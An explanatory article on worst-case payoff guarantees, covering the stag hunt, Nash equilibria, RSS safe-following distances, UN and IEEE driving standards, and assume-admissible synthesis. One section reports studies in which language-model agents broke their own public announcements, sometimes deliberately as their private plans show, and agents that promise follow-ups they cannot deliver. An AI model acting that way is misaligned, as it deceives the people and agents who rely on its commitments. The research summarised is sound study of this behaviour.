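# Worst-case payoff guarantees when other agents deviate from the strategies expected of them

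## What it means to guarantee a payoff against a set of possible behaviours

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what several parties do. The parties, called players, can be people, firms or computer programs. Each player chooses from a set of actions, and every combination of the players' actions gives each player a payoff, a number that measures how good the outcome is for that player.

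A player can guarantee herself a minimum payoff by listing everything the others might do, finding the worst result each of her own options could then bring, and choosing the option whose worst result is best. She will get at least that payoff as long as the others do something on her list. This is more cautious than predicting what the others will do and choosing the action that has the highest payoff if the prediction is right, because that action can be ruinous if they behave even slightly differently. Most of the difficulty lies in deciding how many behaviours to list, and designers of driving rules and designers of poker programs have made very different choices.

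### Best responses and Nash equilibrium

The stag hunt, a game that goes back to the philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau, illustrates the basic notions. Ann and Bob set out separately, and neither knows what the other will do. Catching a stag takes both of them and is worth 4 to each. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. Catching a hare takes only one hunter and is worth 3, whatever the other does.

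| Ann's payoff | Bob hunts stag | Bob hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| Ann hunts stag | 4 | 0 |
| Ann hunts hare | 3 | 3 |

Ann can also randomize, hunting stag with some probability and hare otherwise. A probability distribution over a player's actions is a mixed strategy, and choosing one action outright is the special case in which that action has probability 1. Her expected payoff is the average of her payoffs over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If Bob hunts stag with probability *q*, Ann expects 4*q* from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare. A best response is a strategy with the highest expected payoff against given strategies of the other players. Ann's best response is to hunt stag when *q* is above 0.75 and hare when *q* is below it.

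A profile is a combination of strategies, one for each player. It is a Nash equilibrium when every strategy in it is a best response to the others. *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950) introduced the idea. In that paper, one profile "counters" another if each of its strategies does as well as possible against the other players' strategies in the second profile, and an equilibrium is a profile that counters itself. The stag hunt has three equilibria: both players hunt stag, both hunt hare, or each hunts stag with probability 0.75.

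Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, gave an improved proof that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players may randomise over their actions. Starting from any strategy profile, he shifts some of each player's probability towards the actions that would pay more than the player's current strategy. Because this shift is continuous, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem implies that it leaves at least one profile unchanged. In that profile, no action pays any player more than their current strategy, so the profile is an equilibrium.

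In an equilibrium, no player gains by changing strategy alone, but the definition puts no limit on what a player loses when somebody else changes. If Ann and Bob have both planned to hunt the stag and Bob goes after a hare instead, Bob's payoff falls by 1 and Ann's by 4. Players can also do badly when each of them follows a strategy from some equilibrium. In one of Nash's own examples, two players each choose between two actions, and both receive 1 if their choices match and −10 if they do not. Both ways of matching are equilibria, but players who aim at different ones receive −10 each.

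Von Neumann and Morgenstern, the founders of game theory, discussed this problem in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*. They pointed out that if a theory's rules are optimal for each participant only provided that the others conform, the supposed solution is in doubt when some participants gain by not conforming, especially if those who do conform suffer. They concluded that a satisfactory theory has to provide for "every possible conduct" of the others, including conduct that is irrational by the theory's own standards.

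### The guarantee as a minimum over a set

The set of strategies of the other agents against which a player claims protection is the admissible set. Write S for it, *p* for the player's own strategy, σ for a combination of strategies of the others, and U(*p*, σ) for the resulting expected payoff. The guarantee of *p* against S, or its payoff floor, is the lowest expected payoff that *p* yields against any member of S:

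guarantee(*p*, S) = min over σ in S of U(*p*, σ)

Taking the minimum does not assume that the others are hostile. Bob gains nothing by deserting Ann, and he may do it only because he misread a message or saw a hare run past. The formula assumes that U is known. If it is also uncertain how the environment works, the minimum has to cover possible environments as well as behaviours.

If S contains only the predicted profile, the one combination of strategies that the player expects from the others, then the guarantee is the expected payoff against that prediction. A player who maximises it plays a best response, and if all players do this and predict correctly, they are in a Nash equilibrium. If S instead contains everything that the others can do, a strategy that maximises the guarantee is a security strategy, which Lanzetti, Fricker and colleagues (2025), in *Strategically Robust Game Theory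 via Optimal Transport*, trace to von Neumann and Morgenstern. They think that equilibria are often not robust enough and security strategies often too robust, and they instead use sets of behaviour that surround an equilibrium.

Ann's security strategy is to hunt hare, for a floor of 3. In other games a security strategy is harder to find, because randomising can raise the floor. *Non-Strictly Determined Zero-Sum Games and Mixed Strategies*, a set of worked tables, contains a simple case. A player has two actions, one of which pays 3 or 2 depending on the opponent's choice, while the other pays 1 or 4. Alone, the first action guarantees 2 and the second guarantees 1. Playing the first with probability 0.75 and the second with probability 0.25 raises the floor to 2.5, since the expected payoff is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1 = 2.5 against one choice of the opponent and 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 4 = 2.5 against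 the other. Mixing helps because each action pays more against the choice that makes the other pay less.

That game is zero-sum, meaning that the opponent loses whatever the player wins. The opponent can hold the player to 2.5 by mixing evenly, so 2.5 is the value of the game. *Foundations of Non-Cooperative Games* (2012) defines the value as a number such that one player can be sure of receiving at least that much and the other can be sure of losing no more. Nash noted that the equilibria of a two-player zero-sum game are the pairs of "good strategies" in von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, so a player who uses an equilibrium strategy also has the highest possible guarantee against any opponent behaviour. This need not hold in games that are not zero-sum, such as the stag hunt, where hunting stag belongs to an equilibrium worth 4 but guarantees 0.

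### A floor worked out by hand

Most useful admissible sets lie between the extremes. Suppose Ann and Bob have agreed to hunt stag, and Ann allows for Bob hunting hare instead with probability up to ε. The admissible set then contains every strategy in which Bob hunts hare with probability between 0 and ε. This number ε is Ann's robustness level, the largest deviation from the predicted profile that her guarantee must cover.

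If Bob's actual probability of deserting is *d*, Ann's expected payoff from hunting stag is 4(1 − *d*). This falls as *d* grows, so the worst case in the set is *d* = ε, and hunting stag guarantees her 4(1 − ε). Hunting hare guarantees her 3 for every ε. The two guarantees are equal at ε = 0.25, and hunting stag has the higher guarantee only when ε is below that value.

| ε | Guarantee of stag | Guarantee of hare | Higher floor |
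|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 3 | stag |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 3 | stag |
| 0.25 | 3 | 3 | tie |
| 0.4 | 2.4 | 3 | hare |
| 1 | 0 | 3 | hare |

Ann gains nothing by mixing here. If she hunts stag with probability *p*, her floor is 3 + *p*(1 − 4ε). This is linear in *p*, so her best floor is at *p* = 0 or *p* = 1, unless ε = 1/4, when every *p* gives the same floor.

The 3.6 in the second row is an average over many hunts, since on any single day the stag brings Ann either 4 or nothing. It is guaranteed only if Bob's behaviour lies within the set. If he in fact deserts half the time, hunting stag brings Ann 2 on average, below both the 3.6 she counted on and the 3 she could have had from hares. If she instead sets ε at 0.4 to be safe, she hunts hares, and if Bob then turns out to be perfectly reliable, she gets 1 a day less than she would have from stag.

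Enlarging the set of admissible behaviours either lowers a fixed strategy's guarantee or leaves it unchanged, because the larger set still contains the behaviour that did the most damage in the smaller one. Raising ε from 0.1 to 0.2, for example, lowers the guarantee of stag from 3.6 to 3.2 and leaves that of hare unchanged. Since no strategy's guarantee can rise, the best guarantee a player can reach cannot rise either. This result concerns a single player with fixed payoffs. It does not settle how well everyone fares when all players hedge at once, because each then faces different play from the others.

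### Two meanings of "admissible"

In much of game theory, "admissible" describes a single strategy and means undominated: no alternative does at least as well against every behaviour of the other agents and better against some. If Ann and Bob could also stay at home for a payoff of 1, that option would be dominated, because hunting hare gives a higher payoff whatever the other hunter does. Stag and hare would both be undominated, because each does better than the other against some behaviour of the partner. Here, "admissible" will describe only the set of behaviours that a guarantee covers, and strategies that no alternative dominates will be called "undominated".

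Whether a strategy is in the admissible set need not depend on whether it is dominated. When ε is 0.1, a Bob who always hunts hare is outside Ann's admissible set, although hunting hare is undominated for him. If Ann wants protection against everything Bob might do, the set includes a Bob who stays at home, although staying at home is dominated. A designer may still choose to admit exactly the undominated strategies, as some methods for software components do.

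Assuming undominated play is also different from assuming an equilibrium. Under Nash's stricter notion of dominance, one strategy dominates another only if it pays more against everything the others can do. No equilibrium can contain a strategy dominated in that sense, though it can contain one that is dominated in the weaker sense. In another of Nash's examples, both players receive 1 if each picks their first action, and 0 otherwise. Both picking the second action is an equilibrium, since neither gains by switching alone, yet the second action never does better than the first and sometimes does worse. Nash listed this equilibrium as an example of instability.

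### Why a declared plan does not settle the matter

If Bob announces that he will hunt the stag, Ann might remove his other actions from the admissible set. Nash's theory does not cover such announcements because it assumes that players act independently and without communication. He used the term "cooperative games" for situations in which players can communicate and an umpire enforces the coalitions they form. AI agents from different developers fall between these cases. They can exchange messages freely, but often no umpire enforces what they promise, and one agent generally cannot inspect another's plans. A developer can also replace the model behind an agent from one week to the next, so an agent's record of kept promises may belong to a model that is no longer running.

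In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested how closely nine current language models stick to an announced action in six standard games. They told each model which actions it and the other players had publicly announced, then asked for its private final choice. On average the models departed from their announcement in 56.6% of scenarios, and for most models the accompanying reasoning showed no awareness of breaking a promise. However, the experimenters assigned the announcements, and a model might well give less weight to words it did not write.

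A companion study removed this limitation. In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had groups of five agents play ten rounds. In each round, every agent wrote a private plan, composed its own public announcement and then chose an action. How often agents broke their announcements depended heavily on the game. Llama-4-Maverick did so in 10.2% of cases in a game about overfishing a lake and in 98.6% in a game about visiting a bar that is only enjoyable when it is less than half full. Claude-Opus-4.6's rate ranged from 0% to 61.9%. Both ranges extend from well below Ann's 25% threshold to well above it, so a rate measured in one game is a poor basis for choosing ε in another. Shi and colleagues warn against citing these rates as estimates for deployed systems.

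Seeing the private plans would have helped a partner only some of the time. In the games with the most broken announcements, more than 90% of the breaches already appeared in the plans, but for GPT-5.2, in a game where somebody has to volunteer to give up some payoff, only 4.5% did. An agent can also break its announcement without planning to. *Empty Commitments* (2026) deals with agents that promise what their deployment does not let them deliver, such as an agent that offers to follow up later when nothing will be running to do it.

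The diner's dilemma, one of the six games, shows most clearly how much an agent can lose by trusting the others' announcements. Five players split a restaurant bill equally, and each orders a cheap or an expensive meal. Each gets 3.00 if all order cheap and 2.00 if all order expensive, but the expensive meal is always better for the individual who orders it. Ordering expensive therefore guarantees at least 2.00 whatever the other four do. Llama tended to order cheap when the others announced cheap. As the only Llama among four Claude agents, it averaged 0.02 a round, while the Claude agents averaged 2.62. It did slightly worse, at −0.10, when it announced last, after reading all the other announcements.

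Playing for the highest guaranteed payoff could also leave agents with less. Five GPT-5.2 agents ordered expensive in every round and got 2.00 each, while five Llama agents in a group of their own nearly always ordered cheap and averaged 2.99, even though they had announced that they would order expensive.

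## Automated driving rules: assuming only reasonable behaviour from other drivers

No way of driving is safe against everything other drivers could do. A car in the middle lane of a highway, with other cars ahead, behind and on both sides, cannot stop one of them from steering into it. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, point out that every highway with more than two lanes leads to this situation, so a car that had to avoid it would have to stay in the parking lot.

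An admissible set that contains every possible behaviour is therefore no use to a driver. Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues at the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a much smaller set as part of a body of rules called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). They specify in advance how hard other cars may brake, how fast they may accelerate and how long they may take to react, and they claim a guarantee only against behaviour within those limits. The guarantee does not depend on an equilibrium, on a prediction of what other drivers want, or on whether keeping to the limits is a best response for them.

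Human drivers already assume that others will behave reasonably. The duty of care in tort law requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others, and a driver who allowed for the extreme worst case could not drive at all. RSS expresses five common-sense rules mathematically: do not hit anyone from behind, do not cut in recklessly, do not take the right of way when others have not given it, be careful where visibility is poor, and avoid an accident whenever you can do so without causing another.

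### The safe following distance

The rule against hitting someone from behind is the easiest to work out. If the front car brakes suddenly, the rear car must have left enough room to stop without hitting it.

The rear car does not start to brake until a response time ρ has passed. At its initial speed v_r it would cover v_r·ρ in that time. It may also happen to be speeding up, at a rate of at most a, which adds up to ½·a·ρ² and brings its speed to v_r + ρ·a. A car that brakes at a constant rate b from speed v travels v²/(2b) before it stops. If the rear car is sure to brake at b_min or harder, it therefore needs at most (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) more. The front car also keeps moving while it brakes. If it starts at speed v_f and brakes no harder than b_max, it covers at least v_f²/(2·b_max), and the rear car can use that stretch of road too. The smallest safe distance is the difference, or zero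 if the difference is negative:

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + ρ·a)²/(2·b_min) − v_f²/(2·b_max)

In RSS, b_max is larger than b_min, so once the rear car is faster than the front car, it stays faster until it stops, and the gap keeps shrinking. The gap is therefore smallest either when the front car begins to brake or when both cars have stopped, so it is enough to compare the places where they stop.

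Of the four limits in the formula, only b_max applies to the front car. The response time, the acceleration during it and b_min are commitments about the rear car's own driving, so they are part of its strategy. The admissible set contains every way in which the front car can brake at up to b_max, and the payoff is whether the cars collide. As with Ann's hunt, the worst case lies at the edge of the set, where the front car brakes at b_max.

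Suppose both cars travel at 30 m/s (108 km/h). The rear car has a response time of ρ = 1 s, during which it accelerates at up to a = 3 m/s², and then brakes at b_min = 4 m/s² or harder. The front car brakes at no more than b_max = 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 31.5 m before it brakes and 136.1 m while braking, and the front car covers 56.3 m, so the safe distance is about 111 m. If the rear car must also be safe against a front car that brakes at 10 m/s², the front car's stopping distance falls to 45 m and the safe distance rises to about 123 m.

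| Hardest braking assumed of the front car | Safe distance | Cars per lane per hour at that spacing |
|---|---|---|
| 6 m/s² | 93 m | 1,110 |
| 8 m/s² | 111 m | 930 |
| 10 m/s² | 123 m | 850 |
| no limit | 168 m | 630 |

The last column shows how much road capacity is lost with a larger set, assuming cars five metres long. With no limit on braking, the rear car has to treat every car ahead as if it were already standing still, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that traffic could not flow normally.

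A car can also guard against a larger set of behaviours by driving better itself. If the rear car in the example were sure of braking at 7 m/s² instead of 4, it would need a gap of only 53 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect robotic cars to react faster and brake more effectively than typical human drivers, and suggest setting different limits for the two, and for wet or icy roads.

### From one emergency to a whole journey

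The formula covers a single emergency stop. To cover a whole journey, RSS defines a situation as dangerous whenever the gap is smaller than the safe distance and prescribes a "proper response" to it. For the first ρ seconds of danger, the rear car may do anything except accelerate faster than a. After that, it must brake at b_min or harder until the situation is no longer dangerous. If it is standing still in a dangerous situation, it must not start moving.

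An induction over time proves that a car which always responds properly never hits the car in front. The rules let the rear car start moving only if the gap is safe. From any safe moment, if the situation never becomes dangerous again, there is no collision, because the gap must become unsafe before it can reach zero. If it does become dangerous, the gap at that instant is still just large enough for the emergency stop in the formula, so the rear car's proper response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision. After a stop, the car can start moving again only when the gap is safe, so the argument repeats.

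A busy road adds little difficulty, because each neighbouring car only sets an upper limit on the automated car's acceleration, and obeying the lowest limit satisfies them all. This depends on Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues' definitions, which don't require a front car to speed up when somebody approaches fast from behind. If they did, one rule could require the car to accelerate while another required it to brake for the car ahead. Contradictions also appear where roads of different shapes meet, as at junctions and roundabouts, so RSS needs additional priority rules there. Because RSS considers cars in pairs, it also doesn't address whether a small slowdown grows as it passes down a platoon of vehicles.

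On a single lane, the rear car needs the front car only to brake no harder than b_max and not to reverse. Sideways movement requires more cooperation. Two cars in neighbouring lanes are a safe distance apart if both could accelerate towards each other for the response time, then both brake sideways, and still be separated by a small margin. If only one of them brakes, the distance may not be enough. The general result is therefore that no cars collide on a road whose lanes all have the same shape if every car always responds properly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this "utopia".

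*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) adds a formal proof that the rules for following another car are safe and optimal. The proof is written in KeYmaera X, a program for proving theorems about systems that combine continuous motion with discrete decisions. The paper then translates the model into Python code in a way that preserves the safety proof, so that simulations can be compared with the model. All these results assume that the measured positions and speeds are correct, so they do not protect a car that fails to detect the vehicle ahead.

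### When another driver goes past the limits

Suppose the rear car in the example keeps its 111 m gap and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of the assumed 8. If the rear car accelerates for the full second and then brakes at only 4 m/s², as the rules permit, it needs 11 m more road than it has and hits the stationary front car at about 34 km/h. If it holds its speed during that second before braking just as gently, it stops with 14 m to spare. Harder braking by the front car than the rules assume therefore removes the guarantee but need not cause a crash, because the formula also allows for poor driving by the rear car.

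RSS assigns the blame for such a crash to the driver who did not respond properly. While the gap is unsafe, the front car must brake no harder than b_max, so a rear car that kept to the rules is not responsible. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore promise only that an automated car will never cause an accident, not that it will never be in one. The distinction matters in court, but it does not protect the passengers in the crash, and a front driver may have a good reason to brake at full force.

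The fifth common-sense rule gives some protection when another car fails to respond properly. The RSS car must then avoid the collision, for example by braking or moving over, if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. To find such a manoeuvre, it assumes that the offending car will keep its present acceleration or, if it is braking, will go on braking at the same rate until it stops. This is a single prediction rather than a worst case over a set of possible behaviours, so the manoeuvre may fail if the prediction is wrong.

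### Who fixes the numbers

The rules need values for the limits, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argued that regulators should supply them. Two bodies have since specified what other road users may reasonably do, but they handle the numerical values differently.

IEEE, an engineering association that publishes technical standards, issued standard 2846 in April 2022. According to its scope note (IEEE, 2022), it gives a minimum set of assumptions, with bounds on the "reasonably foreseeable" behaviour of other road users, for developers to use in their safety models. The standard specifies which quantities need a bound in which scenario, but developers have to find the values. For example, a car that follows another needs an upper limit, b_max, on how hard the leader will brake. The standard does not cover errors of perception or prediction, and it offers no guarantee that the whole system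 is safe. A companion guide, IEEE 3321, offers methods for finding the values, including ways to update the assumptions as a scenario unfolds and to validate them against the output of the safety model (IEEE, 2024).

The working group published that guide in April 2025. By May 2026 it had also completed an amendment, 2846a, that adds scenarios and road users, according to a status report from IEEE (2026). The group's eight voting members were then all companies: Aurora, Denso, Fortellix, Qualcomm, Nvidia, Uber, Waymo and Zoox. Government agencies occasionally attended as observers.

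The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), by contrast, contains many fixed numbers, though for a much narrower task. It governs systems that keep a car in its lane, at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The United Nations treaty record lists 57 parties to it and gives January 2021 as the date it took effect. Such a system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable", and the text then spells out several cases:

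- When it follows another car at 60 km/h, it must keep a gap of at least 26.7 m. Above that speed, national rules apply.
- It must not hit a leading car that brakes "up to its full braking performance", unless that car has just cut in too closely.
- It must not hit a slower car that cuts in at a steady speed, as long as the sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the time left before impact is more than v/12 + 0.35 seconds, where v is the difference in speed in m/s.

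The cut-in condition has the same structure as the RSS formula. At a speed difference of 10 m/s, the threshold is about 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 m, made up of 3.5 m for a delay of 0.35 seconds and 8.3 m for braking at 6 m/s². For the leading car, the regulation sets no figure like b_max, so the admissible set includes any braking the car is capable of. Even so, the 26.7 m gap is much shorter than the 49 m that RSS would require at 60 km/h with the example's numbers. It can be enough if the following car performs better than the example assumes. A car that holds its speed for one second and then brakes at 6 m/s² will stop in time behind a leader that brakes at 10 m/s².

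A collision counts as preventable if a simulated "competent and careful" human driver would have avoided it. In one version, this driver takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk, another 0.75 seconds to begin braking, and 0.6 seconds more to reach a deceleration of about 7.6 m/s². In another, the driver anticipates the danger and brakes in proportion to it. The regulation gives both versions as guidance, so a collision after the same cut-in could count as preventable under one but not the other. Outside the listed conditions, the regulation allows that the system might not avoid every collision, but the system must not switch itself off or unreasonably change its control strategy.

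A broader set of UN rules followed on 24 June 2026, when a vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), an automated system must perform at least as well as a competent human driver. Manufacturers must demonstrate this with simulations, track tests and road trials, and keep monitoring the vehicles in service. UN News expected the rules to take effect within about a month, but The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives the date as January 2027. GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulation, identifies the rules as UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26. Its list of follow-up papers includes a British one from September 2026, which found that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching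 provision for assessing them.

### Whether the limits are arbitrary

The mathematics does not determine b_max, and anyone who doubts the chosen value can doubt the guarantee. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021), which expresses RSS in a logic of obligations and permissions, treats the line between assertive and aggressive driving as social because it depends on what a particular society accepts. Another society or committee could therefore draw the line elsewhere.

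Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that the limits are a judgment, but reply that every driver has to make one. A rear driver cannot know how hard the car in front can brake, and assuming the only value that is certain to be safe would bring traffic to a standstill. Regulators can debate a written limit, courts can apply it and engineers can check whether a car respects it. This is a good answer to the complaint that judgment is involved at all, but it does not help in choosing between 8 and 10 m/s².

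Traffic data could help with that choice, and RSS makes the data easier to collect. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject test mileage as the main proof of safety. They calculate that a system averaging one accident every N hours has at least a 13.5% chance of completing N test hours without one. Human drivers have a fatal accident about once in a million hours, so demonstrating a rate a thousand times lower would take roughly 30 billion miles, and the test would have to be repeated after every software change. By contrast, recordings of ordinary traffic can show how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s², and that estimate stays valid after a software update, provided that people do not drive differently around automated cars.

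Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023), in *Extraction of Road Users' Behavior From Realistic Data*, estimated limits on road users' behaviour from nearly three hours of drone recordings of a university campus in Aachen, where the speed limit is 50 km/h. Following the method of IEEE 2846, they looked for behaviour that is "technically possible and with a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", and took the largest observed value of each quantity as its limit. In 328 cases of a car following another vehicle, the vehicle in front never braked harder than about 2.0 m/s².

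Most cars can brake several times harder than that, so a limit taken from such calm traffic would be dangerous. At 50 km/h, with the other numbers from the earlier example, lowering b_max from 8 to 2 m/s² cuts the distance in the formula from 39 m to about 3 m. The proof does not cover this case, because it needs b_max to be larger than b_min. The limit is meant for rare events, and the maximum in a short recording is a poor guide to them. A developer needs to know how often drivers exceed a proposed limit, which a list of maxima does not show. The monitoring that the 2026 UN rules require could eventually supply this information.

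Letting each developer choose its own values can also make those values incompatible. Suppose one company assumes that nobody brakes harder than 8 m/s² and another lets its cars brake at 10. Both can satisfy IEEE 2846, yet a car from the first company can still run into a car from the second. The result that nobody collides if everybody complies holds only when all cars use compatible limits. Companies also have a reason to choose low values, because shorter gaps make the ride faster and the people in the car ahead bear part of the risk.

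## Software components: assuming that the others do not play dominated strategies

Road rules depend on numbers that somebody has to choose, such as the hardest braking a driver must allow for. When the other parties are software components with known goals, a designer can instead derive the admissible set from those goals. The set then contains each component's undominated strategies, leaving out any that the component could replace with a better one at no risk to its goal.

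Computer scientists developed this idea for reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of programs that run indefinitely and respond to their environment. An example is an operating system's scheduler, which decides what task runs next. An engineer states what the program must achieve, and an algorithm searches for a program that achieves it whatever the environment does.

The algorithm treats the interaction as a game on a graph. Each point is a state of the whole system and belongs to one player, who chooses the next state from those connected to it. The game never ends. A strategy fixes a player's choice after every history, and a goal is a set of infinite runs, such as all runs that visit a certain state infinitely often. A player's payoff is 1 if the run meets the goal and 0 otherwise, so a guarantee can only be 1 or 0. A strategy that guarantees 1 whatever the others do is a winning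 strategy, the win-or-lose version of a security strategy. It translates directly into a program that is correct in any environment.

### Why winning against everyone often fails

The usual method assumes that the environment's only aim is to make the program fail. A program that succeeds against such an environment also succeeds in any other, but often no such program exists. Brenguier, Raskin and Sankur illustrate this problem in *Assume-Admissible Synthesis* (2015) with a scheduler that serves a device driver, a program that controls a piece of hardware. The two act in alternate rounds, and in each of its rounds the driver can request task 1, task 2 or both. The scheduler must run task 1 either one or three rounds after a request and task 2 exactly three rounds after a request, and it can never run both at once. The driver's goal is to keep requesting both tasks forever, without requesting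 a task again until the scheduler has run it.

The scheduler has no winning strategy. If the driver requested both tasks at every opportunity, task 2 would soon need every slot and task 1 would never get one. But a driver that did this would also miss its own goal, because it would repeat requests too early. A designer who knows the driver's goal has little reason to prepare for this behaviour.

### Eve and Adam

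For win-or-lose goals, strategy A dominates strategy B if A wins against every behaviour of the other components that B beats, and against at least one more. Game theorists call a strategy admissible if no other strategy dominates it. Under Brenguier and colleagues' rule, assume-admissible synthesis, each component must find a strategy that is admissible for its own goal and wins against every combination of the other components' admissible strategies.

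*Non-Zero Sum Games for Reactive Synthesis*, a 2015 survey by Brenguier, Clemente and colleagues, gives a small example in which Eve is the program and Adam is its environment. Eve's goal is to visit state 4 infinitely often, and Adam's is to visit state 3 infinitely often. The game begins in state 1, where Eve moves to state 2 or state 5. From state 5, neither player can meet their goal. In state 2, Adam can stay as long as he likes or move to state 3. Eve can then keep the game alternating between states 3 and 4.

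| | Adam stays in 2 forever | Adam eventually moves to 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Eve goes to 5 | both lose | both lose |
| Eve goes to 2, later alternates between 3 and 4 | both lose | both win |

Going to 5 loses whatever Adam does, while going to 2 loses only if he stays in 2 forever. The move to 5 is therefore dominated. Going to 2 is still not a winning strategy, because Adam can choose to stay.

If Adam stays forever, however, the game never reaches state 3 and he loses too, whatever Eve does. Moving on would win if Eve alternates. Staying forever is therefore dominated, so it is not in the admissible set, and Eve's plan wins against every strategy that remains.

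Adam's undominated strategies still include waiting a thousand turns before he moves on, because his goal sets no deadline. Eve's goal has no deadline either, so the delay does not hurt her. If she had to reach state 4 within ten turns, her plan would no longer be guaranteed to work.

### Why the solutions fit together

Brenguier and colleagues prove that if every component's strategy satisfies the rule, all the components meet their goals. Each component's strategy is undominated, so it is one of the admissible strategies that the others are guaranteed to win against. The rule must require a component's own strategy to be undominated, because otherwise the component could win against all undominated rivals with a strategy that its rivals had not prepared for.

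If some components switch to any other undominated strategies, the rest are still guaranteed to meet their goals, even if those that switched do not.

The solutions are also rectangular, meaning that each component has its own list of solutions and any combination of choices from the lists works. Nash equilibria often lack this property. In Nash's matching game, for example, players who aim at different equilibria fail to match. Rectangularity lets separate teams write the scheduler and the driver without knowing each other's plans, though they need to know each other's goals. Either team can later replace its program with another solution without telling the other team.

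The matching game also shows that the rule does not always yield a solution. Both actions are undominated, since each wins against one choice of the other player, but neither wins against both. The players therefore still have to agree on something.

### Rules that depend on a shared plan

Brenguier and colleagues compare their rule with several older ones. The simplest requires a program to win only on runs where the environment meets its own goal. Eve can satisfy this by going to state 5, which makes Adam's goal impossible, although she then fails too. Krishna, Mallik and Suman (2026), in *Adaptive Strategies for GR(1) Games*, give a more practical example in which a robot vacuum must keep visiting every room as long as all the doors keep opening. The robot can satisfy that specification by parking beside a door and blocking it forever.

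Assume-guarantee synthesis avoids this by looking for a profile of strategies. All components must meet their goals when they follow the profile, and each component must also meet its goal on any run where all the others meet theirs. In the scheduler example, one solution repeats a fixed cycle in which the driver requests task 1, the scheduler runs it, the driver requests task 2, and the scheduler waits before running it. If either side departs from this sequence, the scheduler stops running tasks and the driver floods it with requests. This satisfies the definition but would be a poor way for an operating system to work. A driver built for one cycle would also trigger this response in a scheduler built for another, so the solutions are not rectangular.

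In rational synthesis, one component, the system, fixes its strategy, and the other components respond with a stable profile, such as a Nash equilibrium among themselves. In the existential version, the system only has to reach its goal under one stable response, so somebody must persuade the others to play that response. In the universal version, the system must reach its goal under every stable response, which is a guarantee in the usual sense with the stable responses as the admissible set. But the other components still have to settle on the same equilibrium, because if they pick their parts from different equilibria, the resulting profile may lie outside the set.

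A set of stable responses can also be empty. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2026) studies how to verify that a strategy enforces a property against all rational responses. In games where each player's payoff is a long-run average, some refined equilibria may not exist, and a strategy would then pass the test only because there were no responses to test it against. Brice instead requires the property to hold against every response that is as rational as possible. This problem does not arise for undominated strategies in the games that Brenguier and colleagues consider, because every player always has at least one.

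### How the computation works and what it costs

For each player, the algorithm gives a state the value 1 if the player can force its goal from there, −1 if the player can't achieve the goal even with everybody's help, and 0 if the outcome depends on the others. An undominated strategy never makes a move that lowers its player's value. This excludes Eve's move to state 5, which lowers her value from 0 to −1.

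The first condition allows Adam to stay in state 2 forever, because his value does not change while he waits. A second condition, which concerns the whole run, rules this out. A player who remains in states of value 1 must meet the goal, and a player who remains in states of value 0 must either meet it or keep returning to states where another player's choice could help. If Adam waits forever, he neither reaches state 3 nor gives Eve a choice.

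Under these conditions, the algorithm can determine from a run whether the moves in it are consistent with undominated strategies. The search then becomes an ordinary game against an adversary, in which the component has a modified goal. It must play an undominated strategy, and it must meet its original goal whenever the others' moves are also consistent with undominated strategies.

Brenguier and colleagues show that deciding whether solutions exist is PSPACE-complete when goals depend on which states recur forever. The memory needed grows only polynomially with the size of the graph, but the known methods can take exponential time. If each goal is to visit certain states infinitely often, as in Eve and Adam's game, polynomial time is enough.

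Rational synthesis can be much harder. *An Automata-Based Approach to Games with ω-Automatic Preferences* (2026) studies games where players can rank infinite runs in more complicated ways. It proves that the existential version is then PSPACE-complete, and that no algorithm can solve the universal version in general, even for two players. The results for the two rules concern different kinds of goals, so the comparison is only rough.

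The graph itself may be enormous. Engineers usually write goals in linear temporal logic, which can express statements such as "every request is eventually granted", and the size of a formula's graph can be doubly exponential in the formula's length. For business processes run by software agents, De Giacomo, Kampik and colleagues (2026) prove in *Formal Foundations of Agentic Business Process Management* that finding an undominated strategy takes doubly exponential time in the worst case, as does ordinary synthesis from such formulas. They expect typical cases to be easier.

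### Randomness and costs

In Brenguier and colleagues' games, players take turns and do not randomise. *Admissibility in Concurrent Games* (Basset, Geeraerts and colleagues, 2017) covers games in which players move simultaneously and can use mixed strategies. Undominated strategies still always exist in these games, and assume-admissible synthesis again reduces to a game against a single adversary, but players in that game have imperfect information.

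Which strategies are undominated now depends on the definition of winning. In part of their example, a player must match the other's choice between two options and can try again after every failure. A player who picks at random each time eventually succeeds with probability 1, though an endless series of failures is still conceivable. If winning means succeeding with probability 1, picking at random dominates always picking the same option. If it means succeeding on every conceivable run, the reverse is true. Two designers who agree on the other component's goal can therefore still disagree about which of its strategies are undominated.

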